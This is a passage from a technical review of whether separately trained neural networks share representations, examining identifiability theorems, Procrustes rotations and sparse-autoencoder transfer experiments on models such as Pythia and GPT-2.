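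This freedom explains why different seeds should end up in different coordinates. Suppose the initial weights are independent draws from one normal distribution, so that a rotated set of initial weights is as probable as the original. Suppose also that the network has no gains and is trained with plain gradient descent. Rotating the weights rotates the gradient in the same way, so training from the rotated start takes rotated versions of the same steps and ends at the rotated network. Every rotated copy of an outcome is then equally likely, and two seeds would share coordinates only by chance. This argument holds whether or not the runs learn the same structure, so it supports neither hypothesis.

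### What ties features to the axes

Real networks break this symmetry in several places, most clearly where a nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. But if we first rotate the vector a quarter turn to $(1, 1)$, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. A general rotation inside an MLP's hidden layer therefore changes the function, and only reorderings and positive rescalings preserve it. The residual stream has no such nonlinearity acting on it directly.

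Normalisation gains affect training because each gain rescales a single entry, and the gain's gradient depends on that entry's value. They don't rule out any rotated solution, since the architecture allows all gains to equal 1.

The optimiser can also favour the axes. Most language models train with Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. Take two weights with a gradient of $(3, 4)$. Adam's first step moves both by the same amount, in the direction $(1, 1)$ up to sign. In axes rotated so that the same gradient is $(5, 0)$, Adam moves along the gradient. So the path of training depends on the choice of axes, unlike in plain gradient descent. De Varda and colleagues cite Elhage and colleagues (2023) and Caples and Neuhaus (2024) for the suggestion that this dependence encourages features to line up with the native axes. The example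 shows only that Adam's steps depend on the axes, and whether features line up with them has to be tested by experiment.

Even if features line up with individual axes, the axes need not match between runs. Adam treats all entries of the residual stream alike, so reordering them is still a symmetry of training. A feature for sentiment could occupy a single entry in every run, but be entry 137 in one and entry 402 in another. A comparison that allows only permutations would reveal this agreement. Using that kind of test, de Varda and colleagues find that native axes match across models only slightly better than randomly rotated ones.

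### Identical outputs force a linear match at the last layer

The symmetries show what may differ between runs. Proofs of what must agree start from the outputs. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, considered models of the form

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x)\cdot g(y'))}.$$

In a language model, $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is a candidate for the next token. The vector $f(x)$, with $M$ entries, is the representation just before the output matrix, and $g(y)$ is that matrix's row for token $y$. Statisticians call a model identifiable if its distribution determines its parameters. Neural networks aren't identifiable because of the symmetries, so Roeder and colleagues asked whether the distribution determines the representation up to a linear map.

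Suppose that a second run, with functions $f'$ and $g'$, assigns the same probabilities to every label for every input. Choose a reference label $y_0$. In the ratio of two probabilities the normalising sum cancels, which leaves

$$\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = (g(y) - g(y_0))\cdot f(x).$$

The left-hand side is the same for both runs, so

$$(g(y) - g(y_0))\cdot f(x) = (g'(y) - g'(y_0))\cdot f'(x).$$

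Now choose $M$ labels whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both runs, and make these vectors the columns of two square matrices $L$ and $L'$. The $M$ equations become one matrix equation, and inverting $L^\top$ gives

$$L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(x) = (L^\top)^{-1}L'^\top f'(x) = A f'(x).$$

The matrix $A$ is invertible because both of its factors are, and it doesn't depend on $x$. The same map therefore applies to every input, which rules out local charts at this layer.

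The theorem still doesn't establish the shared-base hypothesis. The common vector has the layer's full width $M$, so the proof doesn't show that the base is low-dimensional. And $A$ can be any invertible matrix, so two inputs that are close together in one run may be far apart in another. Shi and colleagues prove that in a linear autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it using only linear maps), the training procedure selects the invertible map that the final layer undoes, and so determines whether distances agree between runs. But several of their predictions failed in trained networks outside the theorems' premises, so this explanation doesn't yet extend to ordinary networks.

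The proof also needs at least $M + 1$ labels, a requirement that Roeder and colleagues call diversity. GPT-2 meets it easily, with about 50,000 tokens and a width of 768 to 1,600. An image classifier with ten classes and a last layer of 512 units doesn't meet it, because its label differences span at most nine directions. Activations along the remaining directions don't affect the output, so they can differ between runs in any way.

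Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through each of the four public sizes of GPT-2. They reduced the activations to their leading principal components and looked for the linear maps that maximized the correlation between each pair of models. The last hidden layer correlated much more strongly between models than three earlier layers did, as the theorem would suggest. But the theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because the models differ in size and their output distributions aren't identical. In a smaller experiment on images, linear similarity between separately trained networks rose with the amount of data and with the number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192.

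### Nearly identical outputs do not

Models trained from separate seeds never produce exactly the same probabilities, so the theorem is useful in practice only if models with nearly equal outputs also have representations that are nearly linearly related. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' outputs does not guarantee this.

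The construction gives all output vectors $g(y)$ the same length and points each input's vector $f(x)$ mainly toward the output vector of its most probable label. To make a second model, it shuffles the output vectors among the labels, then moves each input's vector while keeping its length and its angle to the most probable label's output vector. That label's score stays the same, but the other labels' scores change.

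An example with five labels in two dimensions shows that two runs can make nearly the same predictions from vectors that no linear map relates. Run 1 places the output vectors of labels 1 to 5 at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. Run 2 doubles every angle, which puts the same labels at 0, 144, 288, 72 and 216 degrees. In both runs, each input's vector points in the same direction as its label's output vector. When the product of the input and output vector lengths is 10, both runs give the right label a probability of 99.8%, and the divergence between their predictions is 0.022. When the product is 20, the divergence falls to 0.00004. If the labels are equally common, the best linear map from run 1's vectors to run 2's explains none of the variance, however long the vectors are.

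The result doesn't contradict the exact theorem, whose proof relies equally on the log-probabilities of probable and improbable labels. The two runs differ in which wrong labels come closest, but the divergence weights each difference by the label's probability, and the wrong labels' probabilities approach zero as the vectors get longer. In simulations by Nielsen and colleagues, increasing the length of the output vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average canonical correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear match, never exceeded 0.001.

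They found a milder case in practice when they trained ResNet-18 image classifiers with a two-dimensional last layer on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In one run the cluster of trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the average canonical correlation was only 0.55, so nearly equal losses don't guarantee a linear match. This is not an example of the theorem, however, because the divergence between the two runs was about 1.1, which is far from small. In two dimensions, each of the ten clusters can also have only a few neighbours, so chance has an unusually large effect on their arrangement.

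The problem may affect language models less, because many contexts have several plausible continuations and the training loss then constrains more than one score. But Nielsen and colleagues point out that often only a few tokens are plausible, which leaves tens of thousands of scores almost unconstrained.

A different measure of closeness between models does guarantee similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues compare the log-probabilities of labels after dividing by how much they vary, so that improbable labels count as much as probable ones. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the dissimilarity between representations, measured from 0 to 1, is at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the dimension of the representation. For $M = 512$, the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.001. Even the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for it to apply.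 In a synthetic classification task, networks with wider hidden layers had both smaller distances and more similar representations, so training may produce more agreement than the worst case suggests.

### Distances and the middle layers

Roeder's proof depends on the representation entering the output through a dot product, so it does not cover middle layers, which reach the output only through further nonlinear layers. Nielsen and colleagues described the identifiability of such layers as an open problem. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) have since partly answered it in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*.

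A network can be split into an early part $f$, which produces the middle layer, and a late part $g$, which turns that layer into outputs. In the simplest case, $g$ preserves all distances, so the distance between two inputs in the middle layer equals the distance between their outputs. Two runs with the same outputs then have the same distances in the middle layer, which means their middle-layer points differ only by a shift and a rotation or reflection.

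Their theorem allows $g$ to stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of up to $1 + L$. The middle layers of two runs then match, after the best rigid map, to within an error of

$$\varepsilon = c\,\sqrt{2L + L^2}\;\Delta,$$

where $c$ and $\Delta$ don't depend on the model. The error grows quickly with the distortion. The square root is 0.14 for a distortion of 1%, 0.46 for 10% and 1.73 when distances can double. If the condition holds, the conclusion is closer to the shared-base picture than Roeder's.

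Nelson and colleagues say that the condition is difficult to test, and point out that several popular ways of stabilising training push networks toward it. But it is doubtful that language models satisfy it. A language model has to give nearly the same prediction after many different texts, so its later layers must shrink some distances severely. The theorem suits an autoencoder better, because rebuilding the input requires keeping different inputs apart. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of small autoencoders on handwritten digits and varied how much the late part could distort distances. The runs matched more closely when there was less distortion.

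The theorem also assumes that both runs have reached the best possible loss with unlimited data. It covers only agreement between runs, which Nelson and colleagues call statistical identifiability. They distinguish this from structural identifiability, in which the runs also recover the factors that generated the data. Runs could agree perfectly on a representation that matches none of those factors.

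### The contravariance argument

A more ambitious theory holds that the axes should also agree. Cao and Yamins (2024) proposed the contravariance principle that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more alike. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns this into theorems, mainly to explain why trained networks resemble brains. In its terms, two layers are weakly aligned if a one-to-one affine map converts one run's values, taken before the nonlinearity, into the other's. Strong alignment also requires each coordinate of one run to equal a single coordinate of the other, up to a scale factor.

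The starting theorem assumes weak alignment at two adjacent layers and derives strong alignment at the earlier one. The ReLU proof uses creases in the function between the layers, where some neuron's value $z_j$ crosses zero and the slope changes. The function is affine everywhere else. A one-to-one affine map can't create or remove a crease, so if such maps link the two runs on both sides of the nonlinearity, the runs must have their creases in the same places. Each crease is the flat surface where one neuron's value is zero, and two affine functions that are zero on the same flat surface are multiples of each other. Each neuron in one run therefore corresponds to a neuron in the other.

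This applies only to used neurons, meaning those that have inputs on both sides of the crease and whose output the next layer uses. Let $m$ be the smallest number of used neurons that any network of the same general design needs to reach a given loss, and let $d$ be the width of the layer. The theorem guarantees partners for a share $m/d$ of the neurons. Yamins and Nayebi argue that this share is often moderate or high in real networks, partly because larger models keep improving, but they don't calculate it. McCann's bracket task suggests that it can be small. His hand-written solution uses 15 neurons, and the trained networks have 256 in each layer. If 15 are enough to reach the same loss, the guarantee covers at most 6% of a layer.

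The zippering theorem shows that weak alignment at the final layer alone implies strong alignment at every earlier layer. The proof works backward through the layers. If two runs produce the same values at one layer, both express the same function as a weighted sum of nonlinear units, and for nearly all weights this is possible only if the units themselves match. Yamins and Nayebi say that ChatGPT-5.5-Pro suggested important steps of the proof and that they verified the final version themselves.

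The theorem would settle the matter in favour of agreement if its assumptions held for trained networks, but each of them is open to question:

- The final layers must align. Roeder's theorem delivers this for identical outputs, but Nielsen's construction shows that a small divergence between outputs doesn't.
- Each layer must be minimal, with no redundant units. Even in McCann's small bracket network, removing either of two of the eight attention heads raised the loss by less than 0.0001.
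- The weights must avoid an exceptional set on which the proof fails. This set has zero volume, but training doesn't pick weights uniformly, and Yamins and Nayebi leave its behaviour to future work.

The version for approximate alignment adds a difficulty of its own. With $e$ as the error at the final layer, $d$ as the width of an earlier layer and $\theta$ as the required accuracy of each match, the share of aligned axes at that layer is at least

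$$1 - \frac{e^2 \prod_\ell L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2 d},$$

where $L_\ell$ bounds how much the error can grow in one step backward. Suppose that it can double at each of six steps, in layers of 2,048 neurons, and that a match must be 90% accurate. An error of 0.01 at the end then guarantees partners for 98% of the neurons, but an error of 0.1 guarantees none. Nobody has calculated the real constants for any standard network.

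The measurements are mixed. In 2025, Thobani and colleagues compared seeds of an image classifier and found that they matched closely under linear maps before each nonlinearity but much less well after it. Yamins and Nayebi take this as evidence that successive layers repeatedly discard what is specific to each seed. But if each neuron in one run were a positive multiple of a neuron in the other, the runs would match just as well after the nonlinearity, so these networks differ noticeably from the theorem's ideal. Strong alignment in language models is harder to reconcile with the results of Gurnee and colleagues, who found that only 1% to 5% of GPT-2's neurons passed their test for a counterpart in other seeds.

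Yamins and Nayebi derive strong alignment for the MLP and attention parts of transformers but only weak alignment for the residual stream. This fits the symmetry argument, since nothing in the architecture prevents a rotation of the stream. Two runs could therefore match neuron by neuron inside their MLPs while their residual streams differ by an arbitrary rotation.

### Room for local charts

Roeder's exact theorem about outputs puts almost no limit on a middle layer. Suppose we rotate a trained language model's middle-layer activations for program code but not for prose, and the later layers detect which kind of text they have received and undo the rotation. The outputs and the last layer stay the same, so the theorem holds for the original and modified models, yet no single rotation matches their middle layers on both kinds of text. A large enough network could compute this. If the assumptions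 of the zippering theorem hold, such pairs of models are extremely rare among all possible weights, but no theorem shows that gradient descent avoids them.

Theory therefore supports a single map most firmly at the last layer, and only for runs whose outputs agree in detail, including on improbable tokens. The Pythia seeds don't meet that condition because they disagree on many test questions. For middle layers, theory supports a shared rotation only if later layers barely distort distances, and shared neurons only if the networks have little redundancy. None of these theorems implies that the shared part has fewer dimensions than the layer, so the claim that the shared base is low-dimensional has to rest on experiments.

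## Does one rotation turn one run's representation into another's?

One rotation per pair of runs removes much of the mismatch between the residual streams of small transformers. The exact amount is less clear, because the published scores don't measure how closely one run's rotated vectors match the other's for each token. The most direct evidence comes from McCann, who argues that two runs differ mainly by a random rotation. De Varda and colleagues compared individual units and found that separately trained models weakly tend to share axes, which a purely random rotation would not produce.

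### Finding the best rotation

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ hold the activations of two runs for the same tokens, with one row per token, after subtracting each run's average vector. The Procrustes rotation is the orthogonal matrix $R$ that minimises the squared distance between $X_2R$ and $X_1$. Multiplying out gives

$$\lVert X_2 R - X_1 \rVert^2 = \lVert X_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert X_2 \rVert^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R^\top X_2^\top X_1).$$

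Only the last term depends on $R$, since rotation preserves lengths, so the best $R$ makes the trace as large as possible. To find it, take the singular value decomposition $X_2^\top X_1 = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ has the non-negative singular values $\sigma_i$ on its diagonal. With $Q = V^\top R^\top U$, the trace becomes

$$\mathrm{tr}(Q\,\Sigma) = \sum_i q_{ii}\,\sigma_i .$$

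$Q$ is also orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1. The sum is therefore largest when $Q$ is the identity, which gives $R = UV^\top$.

For example, suppose that run 1 represents four tokens as $(0,2)$, $(0,-2)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$, and run 2 represents them as $(2,0)$, $(-2,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Then

$$X_2^\top X_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 8 \\ -2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

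The singular values are 8 and 2, and $R$ is a quarter turn that maps run 2 exactly onto run 1.

If we drop the last two tokens, the singular values become 8 and 0. Run 2 no longer varies along its second axis, so $R$ can map that axis to either of two opposite directions without affecting the fit. In 512 dimensions, the same problem can leave most of $R$ undetermined. If both runs vary in only 50 dimensions, any rotation of the other 462 fits equally well, and the computed $R$ will include an arbitrary one.

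### Applying one run's autoencoder to another run

McCann fitted a rotation for each pair of runs at several points along the residual stream. He then applied the first run's SAE to the second run's activations, with and without the rotation, and computed the explained variance. He did this for two groups of bracket networks, one with shared input and output weights and one fully independent, and for nine seeds of Pythia-70m. He also compared two checkpoints of a single run in each type of model. The last column below gives the expected distance of a random rotation from the identity matrix.

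| Comparison | Explained variance, unrotated | Explained variance, rotated | Distance of $R$ from identity | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket networks, shared input and output weights | Negative at every inner site | 0.976 to 0.990 | 9.4 to 10.7 | 11.31 |
| Bracket networks, independent | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 | 10.80 to 11.25 | 11.31 |
| Pythia-70m, nine seeds | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 | 31.99 on average | 32.00 |
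| One bracket run, steps 30,000 and 58,000 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.98 to 0.999 | 2.9 to 10.4 | 11.31 |
| One Pythia-70m run, steps 3,000 and 143,000 | −0.86 | 0.73 | 16.81 | 32.00 |

The SAEs had eight times as many features as the layer had dimensions. With 32 times as many, the unrotated score fell as low as −6.56 in the bracket networks. In Pythia, the unrotated score was negative at every site from the output of layer 2 onward (counting layers from 0). The rotated score was highest in the middle layers and lowest just before the first layer.

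The rotation is unlikely to have succeeded by overfitting, because it has only 130,816 adjustable parameters and was fit to about 33.6 million Pythia activation values, taken from 256 passages of 256 tokens. The bracket results are also within 0.025 of the SAE's scores on its own network.

The Pythia checkpoint comparison is much weaker evidence, because it covers one layer of one run at two steps. McCann calls it the most dubious part of the experiment in a blog post on the work, *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026). The SAE had scored 0.907 on its own checkpoint, so a rotation recovers most of the lost score but leaves a clear gap. Two checkpoints 140,000 steps apart may well differ in both what they represent and their coordinates.

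### What the reconstruction score misses

A high rotated score does not show that the two runs represent each token in the same way, because the SAE reconstructs each vector without comparing it with the other run's vector for the same token. If we shuffled run 1's own activations among the tokens, almost every token would have the wrong vector, but the SAE would reconstruct the vectors exactly as well as before.

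As a baseline, McCann generated random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the bracket networks' activations and passed them through the SAE. Explained variance was still between 0.94 and 0.98, even though these vectors contained no features. He cites this to show how badly the unrotated transfer does, but it also means that most of the recovery to 0.976–0.990 requires only that the rotation line up the directions in which the two runs vary most. This is real agreement, since the runs could have failed to match even in this way, but it is much weaker than sharing a dictionary of features.

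In another measurement, McCann compared the runs token by token, applying the same SAE to both and correlating each feature's strength across tokens. In Pythia, the average correlation at each site was between 0.01 and 0.08 without the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 with it. Even a correlation of 0.44 means that one run's feature strengths explain only about 19% of the variance in the other's. Between 15% and 51% of features, depending on the site, had a correlation above 0.5. The bracket networks had higher averages, from 0.27 to 0.74, but the same features reached 0.96 to 1.00 when he compared a network with itself. The difference that remains after the rotation therefore seems large, although McCann describes it as a small residual.

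The low correlations may still exaggerate the disagreement. A feature is active only when its input exceeds a threshold, so a small error in the rotated vector can switch it on or off. Individual features are therefore a much stricter test of the rotation than reconstruction is.

The shared-base hypothesis needs a more direct number, the explained variance of run 1's vectors when the rotated vectors of run 2 serve as the prediction. McCann doesn't report it, but anyone who has fitted the rotation can compute it from the singular values. When the two runs have the same total variance, it equals

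$$\mathrm{EV} = \frac{2\sum_i \sigma_i}{\lVert X_1 \rVert^2} - 1 .$$

A few extreme tokens could inflate this score too. In most of their models, de Varda and colleagues found that the activation vector for the first token of a sentence was orders of magnitude longer than those for the other tokens, so they left it out. McCann describes no such step. If one token in every 256 had a vector 100 times as long as the rest, it would account for over 97% of the total squared length. A rotation that aligned only that token's direction would then score highly.

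The results also don't show that a rotation is the best kind of map. McCann claims that the best map between seeds is orthogonal, which would be a stronger result than earlier work with general linear maps. His evidence is that $R$ has an operator norm of 1.000, but the Procrustes formula can only return orthogonal matrices, which always have that norm. To support the claim, he would need to fit an unrestricted linear map and show that it did no better on new tokens.

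### How random is the rotation?

McCann also concludes that $R$ is a draw from the uniform (Haar) distribution over rotations. By the symmetry argument, such a draw would not be evidence about whether the runs share content. But it would mean that no axis or direction stays fixed across seeds, and the blog post singles out this claim as one that needs outside scrutiny.

His first piece of evidence is the distance from the identity. For any orthogonal matrix of width $d$,

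$$\lVert R - I \rVert^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R).$$

The trace of a random rotation averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1, so its distance from the identity is close to $\sqrt{2d}$, or 32 for Pythia-70m. The observed average of 31.99 shows only that the diagonal entries of $R$ sum to nearly zero. Many highly structured matrices have the same property. For instance, a permutation that moves every unit has only zeros on its diagonal, so it lies exactly 32 from the identity.

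Directions with little variance cause a further problem, as McCann's comparison of bracket checkpoints shows. At the input embedding, $R$ was 10.4 from the identity, close to the 11.31 expected of a random rotation. Yet the SAE transferred between the two checkpoints without rotation, with an explained variance of at least 0.90. If the embeddings had turned that far, the transfer should have failed, as it did between seeds.

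This is probably because the embeddings use only part of the space. The bracket task has nine meaningful tokens and a six-dimensional positional signal, so its input vectors span at most 15 of the 64 dimensions. A matrix that leaves those 15 unchanged and is random in the other 49 would be about $\sqrt{128 - 30} \approx 9.9$ from the identity. Most of the measured distance therefore probably comes from dimensions that the network wasn't using at that point.

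The same could be true in Pythia. McCann describes the activations before its first layer as extremely low-rank, which leaves much of $R$ undetermined at that site. Yet the distance barely varied across all sites and pairs of runs, so the test gives the same result whether or not the data determine the rotation.

He also compared the eigenvalues of $R$ with those of random rotations. The eigenvalues of an orthogonal matrix lie on the unit circle in the complex plane, so he compared their angles, pooling 28,672 eigenvalues from 56 fitted rotations and 5,120 from random ones. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave a gap of 0.0027 and a p-value of 1.000. Testing each fitted rotation separately also gave p-values of about 1.

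The test's p-values assume independent observations, but the eigenvalues of one matrix aren't independent. In a random rotation they repel each other, which spreads them around the circle far more evenly than independent draws. Two independent samples of these sizes from the same distribution would typically show a gap of about 0.013, nearly five times the gap McCann found. If every $R$ were random and the p-values were valid, the p-values should be scattered between 0 and 1 instead of all lying near 1. Testing each rotation separately doesn't fix this, because the dependence is within each matrix.

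The eigenvalue test would also miss some obvious structure. A permutation that moves each of the 512 units along by one place, and the last to the front, has eigenvalues spaced evenly around the unit circle. It would pass both this test and the distance test, although it only reorders the native axes.

McCann also checked whether $R$ was close to a permutation. The closest permutation was at an average distance of 29.6, only about 7% nearer than the identity, so $R$ is certainly not just a reordering of units. He attributes the 7% entirely to searching for the best permutation, which always finds some chance agreement, but the distance is slightly too small for that. In a random rotation of this width, the largest entry in each row averages about 0.134. Even if every row could use its largest entry, the best permutation would be about $\sqrt{1024 - 138} \approx 29.8$ away, and the distances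 McCann found varied by only 0.03. The fitted rotations may therefore align with the native axes a little more than chance would allow. This evidence is only suggestive, because a search that also allowed sign changes could reach about 29.6 for a random rotation.

### Dictionaries that match too well

One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. He trained a separate SAE on each Pythia run and matched their decoder columns in the original coordinates, before any rotation. In the intermediate layers, at least 99% of the columns had a partner in the other run with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average best-match similarity was 0.91 to 0.93.

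If the second run stored the same features in randomly rotated coordinates, its decoder columns would be rotated too, and they should match the first run's no better than random directions would. Each dictionary has 4,096 columns in 512 dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in that space has a standard deviation of 0.044, so the highest of 4,096 such cosines averages about 0.16, far below 0.91.

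McCann's explanation is that the decoders match while the encoders use a rotated frame. This doesn't work for an ordinary SAE, because the encoder takes in the same vectors that the decoder has to reconstruct. If those vectors rotate, the encoder and decoder must both rotate with them.

Even two SAEs trained on the same network usually agree much less than this. EleutherAI trained two SAEs from different initialisations on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160m and found that only 53% of features were shared, meaning that their encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity above 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B. These criteria and layers differ from McCann's, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still,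 they would make a near-perfect match between SAEs on different networks surprising.

The simplest explanation is that McCann started all his SAEs from the same random weights. Columns that moved only a little during training would then still resemble each other, whatever the networks had learned. An SAE with eight times as many columns as dimensions can reconstruct vectors fairly well even if its columns stay near their random starting points, which would also help explain its good score on Gaussian noise. McCann doesn't state how he initialised the SAEs, so this is a conjecture.

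One could easily check this by retraining the SAEs with a different seed for each, or by applying $R$ to one run's decoder columns before matching them. If the runs share features, the rotated columns should match well. If the similarity comes from a common starting point, the rotation should lower the average to about 0.16. Until someone has done one of these checks, the decoder similarities are not evidence that the runs share features.

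### Steering vectors and weights

According to the abstract of McCann's preprint, the fitted rotation transfers both SAEs and steering vectors between runs. His experiments don't test this for steering vectors, because in all of them he added a vector built on one run to another run unchanged.

In the bracket networks with shared input and output weights, some vectors transferred between runs better than others. One that shifted the network's count of open brackets worked almost equally well in the other runs, probably because the frozen output weights fix the direction that encodes the count. Another, which suppressed the signal for an invalid string, needed about four times the dose in the other runs. A third, which amplified the signal for closing brackets, had no effect on the original run at a low dose but lowered the other runs' accuracy by 0.18.

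In Pythia, McCann used vectors for sentiment, names, and large versus small numbers. At every dose, all three changed the other seeds' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original run's. He calls this inverted transfer, and the blog post describes such vectors as steering the opposite way. But he measured the effect in Pythia by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and can't show the direction of a change. A random rotation also shouldn't cause a reversal, because it would leave the original vector almost perpendicular to the correct one. Adding the original vector should therefore disturb the model without pushing sentiment either way.

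The preprint lists successful steering with rotated vectors among its predictions and describes it as qualitatively confirmed, but the experiments confirm only that unrotated vectors fail. *Features of SAEs are universal* is clearer on this point because it lists the benefit of rotating the vectors among the results whose absence would change McCann's mind.

The bracket networks also match less closely in their weights than in their activations. McCann aligned the weights of four runs with those of a fifth, using all the symmetries of the architecture, and the worst remaining error was at least 264 times the threshold he had set in advance. He then removed each of the eight attention heads and two MLPs in turn and measured how much the loss increased. The increases in one run correlated with those in the others at only 0.52 to 0.69, although these runs share their input and output weights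 and one would therefore expect unusually good agreement. Two networks can thus produce similar outputs, and have activations that a rotation aligns fairly well, even when their corresponding components contribute differently to the result.

McCann goes further and argues that the rotation that best aligns the weights is irreconcilable with the one that best aligns the activations. He searched for a compromise by minimising

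$$(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{weight error} + \lambda\cdot\text{activation error}$$

for $\lambda$ equal to 0, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. Whenever he included the activation error, the search ended with both errors larger than before. This probably reflects a fault in the search. At $\lambda = 1$ the formula contains only the activation error, and the Procrustes rotation minimises that exactly, so a working search should have reduced it. For the two largest values, $1 - \lambda$ is negative, and the formula as printed rewards a poor match between the weights.

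### Do the native axes matter?

If the rotation between runs were random, a network's own units would be no better as axes than any other set of axes. De Varda and colleagues tested this in twelve language models from six families, using a method that Khosla and colleagues introduced earlier in 2026 for vision and hearing. They gave two models the same 627 sentences, averaged each unit's activation over each sentence's tokens, and scored the pair by how well their best-matched units correlated on new sentences.

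Next they rotated one model's activations and repeated the matching. Rotation preserves all distances between sentences, so any drop in the score must come from the loss of the native axes. They varied the amount of rotation from none to a completely random rotation, and averaged the results over ten random rotations.

With Pythia-160M as the reference, the average correlation was 0.27 for the native axes and 0.25 for random ones. The difference was small (0.021, 95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), but the native axes scored higher in all twelve pairs of models, and the score fell steadily as the rotation increased. The two seeds of Pythia-160M matched best but lost about as much under rotation as the other pairs. Sharing an architecture and size therefore raised the models' overall agreement without noticeably increasing the advantage of native axes over random ones.

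Random axes still score 0.25 because each unit has hundreds of possible partners, and a few strong directions in a representation will show up in almost any set of axes. Most of the agreement between units therefore doesn't depend on which axes the models use. Gurnee and colleagues subtracted a baseline of this kind when they counted universal neurons.

De Varda and colleagues found the same preference for single units when they compared models with brain activity and linguistic features instead of with a second model. Single units predicted activity in the language areas of the human brain better than random axes did, with average correlations of 0.065 against 0.054 in one experiment and 0.071 against 0.052 in another. Single units also better tracked grammatical correctness, word categories and the emotional and sensory associations of words. Their advantage on these features ranged from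 0.018 to 0.054 and held for at least nine of the twelve models on each type of feature.

To see how far the native axes were from the best possible ones, De Varda and colleagues searched for the rotation that gave the highest matching score and tested it on new data. It scored higher than the native axes for every model and every target, by a wide margin between pairs of models and for linguistic features. A single rotation fitted to all 16 feature tasks did nearly as well as a separate one for each. Its average correlations were 0.78 for grammar, 0.68 for the inflection of invented words, and 0.58 to 0.60 for the three kinds of word meaning. The models' representations therefore have good axes for these properties, but each axis combines many units, which is why the researchers call the native axes "partially canonical".

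Khosla and colleagues had found a stronger effect in image and sound networks and in sensory areas of the brain, where the native axes came much closer to the best rotation. De Varda and colleagues suggest that a language model has to reuse the same units for grammar, meaning and much else, which leaves less room for dedicated axes. They haven't tested this explanation, and architectural differences between the networks could also be responsible.

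The preference for native axes develops during training. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia seeds at five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, at 29 checkpoints. At initialisation, the native axes had an average advantage of 0.003, which was not statistically significant. The advantage grew to 0.014 by step 143,000, mostly after step 30,000. In all but the smallest model, the overall matching score peaked between steps 500 and 2,000, fell, and then partly recovered. Over the same period, seeds of each of the two largest models became steadily more alike in the distances between sentences. Two runs can therefore become more similar in geometry while their individual units match less well than they did early in training.

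De Varda and colleagues propose that the preference originates in the MLPs and reaches the residual stream through the MLPs' output weights, since Adam scales the update of each of these weights separately. If a few neurons supply most of the input to one entry of the stream, that entry will respond to roughly the same things as those neurons, and it will recur across seeds if they do. One could test this by checking whether the entries that match best across seeds get their input from neurons that also match well.

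### A weak preference inside a random-looking rotation

These results rule out a perfectly random rotation if the preference is real, but they are compatible with everything McCann measured. Suppose every unit in run 2 has one counterpart in run 1, at a different position, and $R$ gives that counterpart a weight of 0.1 and spreads the remaining weight at random over the other units. The counterpart's weight is then more than twice the size of a typical entry in a random rotation (about 0.044), but it contributes only 1% of the unit's squared weights.

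McCann's comparison with the identity could not detect this. Shuffling 512 units at random leaves about one in its original place, so the trace of $R$ changes by about 0.1 and its distance from the identity by 0.003. Even the comparison with permutations could easily miss it. The permutation that pairs every unit with its true counterpart would be $\sqrt{1024 - 102.4} \approx 30.4$ from $R$. McCann's search found a permutation only 29.6 away, mostly through chance agreement, so many wrong pairings would be closer to $R$ than the right one.

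De Varda and colleagues' method is more sensitive because it compares each set of units with rotated copies of itself and averages over hundreds of units, so a slight advantage per unit can be detected. It also standardises every unit first, whereas the Procrustes rotation depends mainly on the directions with the most variance. A preference among low-variance units would hardly affect the fitted rotation, even if consistent across seeds.

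## Do runs share individual features, or only the space the features span?

A shared base requires only that runs agree on a small space and on where each input lies in it, while a common dictionary of features also requires them to agree on particular directions within that space. A rotation can line up the main directions of variation in two runs without matching any individual feature, and McCann's reconstruction scores could not distinguish a shared space from shared features. Most evidence about individual feature directions comes from SAEs, but two SAEs can disagree even on the same network, which limits what can be learned from them about different networks.

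### Matching directions and comparing spaces

An SAE's features have no fixed order, so researchers must pair them before comparing two dictionaries. They usually measure similarity by the cosine between decoder columns, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The simplest rule pairs each feature with its most similar counterpart and lets several features share a match. One-to-one assignment, usually computed with the Hungarian algorithm, maximises the total similarity while using each feature only once. The mutual-nearest-neighbour rule keeps a pair only if each feature is the other's best match.

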